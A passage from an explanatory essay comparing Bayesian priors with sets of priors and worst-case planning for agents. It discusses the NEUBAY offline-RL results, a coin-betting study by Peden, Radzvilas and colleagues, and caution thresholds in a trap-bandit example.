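NEUBAY set a new record on seven datasets, but only three of those gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour, and on 5 of the 7 with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage. On datasets covering a narrow range of behaviour, it was among the best on 3 of 15. Averaging therefore did best when the recorded behaviour was poor enough to leave room for improvement or varied enough to support a good model.

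The rivals differed from NEUBAY in many ways besides caution, so Ni and colleagues also added a penalty for uncertainty to NEUBAY itself. On D4RL locomotion, a small penalty left the average score almost unchanged at 80.4, and the largest reduced it to 57.4. But on one dataset, with medium-quality recordings of a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison slightly favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for that version. They did so by testing policies in the true environment, which is common in this field but impossible for designers of an agent that must work the first time.

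NEUBAY still limits its reliance on its models by stopping an imagined sequence of steps when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recordings. Stopping much sooner hurt performance because the agent then relied on inflated estimates of future reward. With the strictest threshold, the D4RL locomotion average fell to 22.5.

### Bets on a coin

In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) compared one prior with a set more directly. In each game, a simulated player sees four new tosses of a coin, then may buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 on heads, at a random price between 0 and 1, or do neither. The player plays 1,000 games with the same coin and remembers earlier tosses. Each coin's chance of heads is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

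A player called Stan starts with a single uniform prior over the coin's bias. The main rival starts with a set of Beta priors with initial estimates from 0.01 to 0.99 and a strength of 100. It uses Hurwicz's rule, with a weight of 3/4 on the best case and 1/4 on the worst. The rival did about as well as Stan when the coin's bias was moderate and worse when it was extreme. In earlier studies of the same task, this optimistic rule had done better than the other rules for sets, but no player with a set had beaten Stan overall.

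In one game, a coin has a 0.9 chance of landing heads, the player has seen eight heads in nine tosses, and a ticket that pays 1 on heads costs 0.70. Stan estimates the chance of heads at 0.82 and buys, for a true expected gain of 0.20. The rival's estimates of that chance range from 0.08 to 0.98. Under its rule, selling is worth 0.39 and buying 0.06, so it sells and loses 0.20 on average. A maximin player with the same set of estimates would neither buy nor sell.

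The strength of the priors causes most of the damage. If the set contained only Beta priors of strength 3, with starting estimates from 1/3 to 2/3, the estimates after the same nine tosses would range from 0.75 to 0.83, and even a maximin player would buy. Peden and colleagues expect narrower sets to perform better but object that such sets represent less of the player's initial ignorance. They call this trade-off the Ambiguity Dilemma.

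They also tested a faster update, which drops distributions whose relative likelihood is too low. It brought no significant improvement, and it can lead to a guaranteed loss because the player drops distributions separately for heads and for tails. After three heads in four tosses, such a player would pay 0.60 each for a ticket on heads and a ticket on tails, although the two together pay exactly 1.

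The task suits Stan well because the true coin is among Stan's models, evidence arrives whether or not the player bets, and no single loss can exceed 1. The result is good evidence against wide sets of stubborn priors in repeated low-stakes decisions, but it can't show how agents should handle missing models or irreversible mistakes.

### How much weight a disaster needs

Worst-case planning is most attractive when a mistake could be catastrophic, but a Bayesian agent can be just as cautious in such cases. Suppose that being cautious costs c if the world is safe and saves L if it is dangerous. An agent that gives dangerous worlds a total probability of w will be cautious whenever

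w > c / (c + L).

In the trap bandit, this threshold was 4%. If caution loses 1 point and a disaster loses 10,000, the threshold is about 0.01%. In that case, designers don't need to decide whether the danger has a probability of 1% or 20%, because the agent will be cautious either way.

When the stakes are smaller, the exact weight matters more. If caution loses 1 when it isn't needed and gains 2 when it is, it's worthwhile only when the probability that it's needed is above 1/3. Designers who think that probability could be anything from 0.2 to 0.5 have to guess which side of 1/3 it falls on, but a worst-case planner doesn't need the guess. If the possible loss is extremely large, the Bayesian agent can become as cautious as a worst-case planner. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing a trillion would make it turn down a gain of 100.

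The Bayesian agent's caution can also fade. In the trap bandit, the trap goes off on about 1% of pulls. If the agent starts with a 5% prior on the risky world and receives records of 24 safe pulls, the probability it assigns to that world falls below 4% and it starts using the dangerous arm. With a 50% prior, this would take 317 safe pulls. A worst-case planner that kept the risky world in its set would keep avoiding the arm. That would be the better response if the records came from someone who wanted to make the agent less cautious, but it would forgo reward if the records were honest and the arm was safe.
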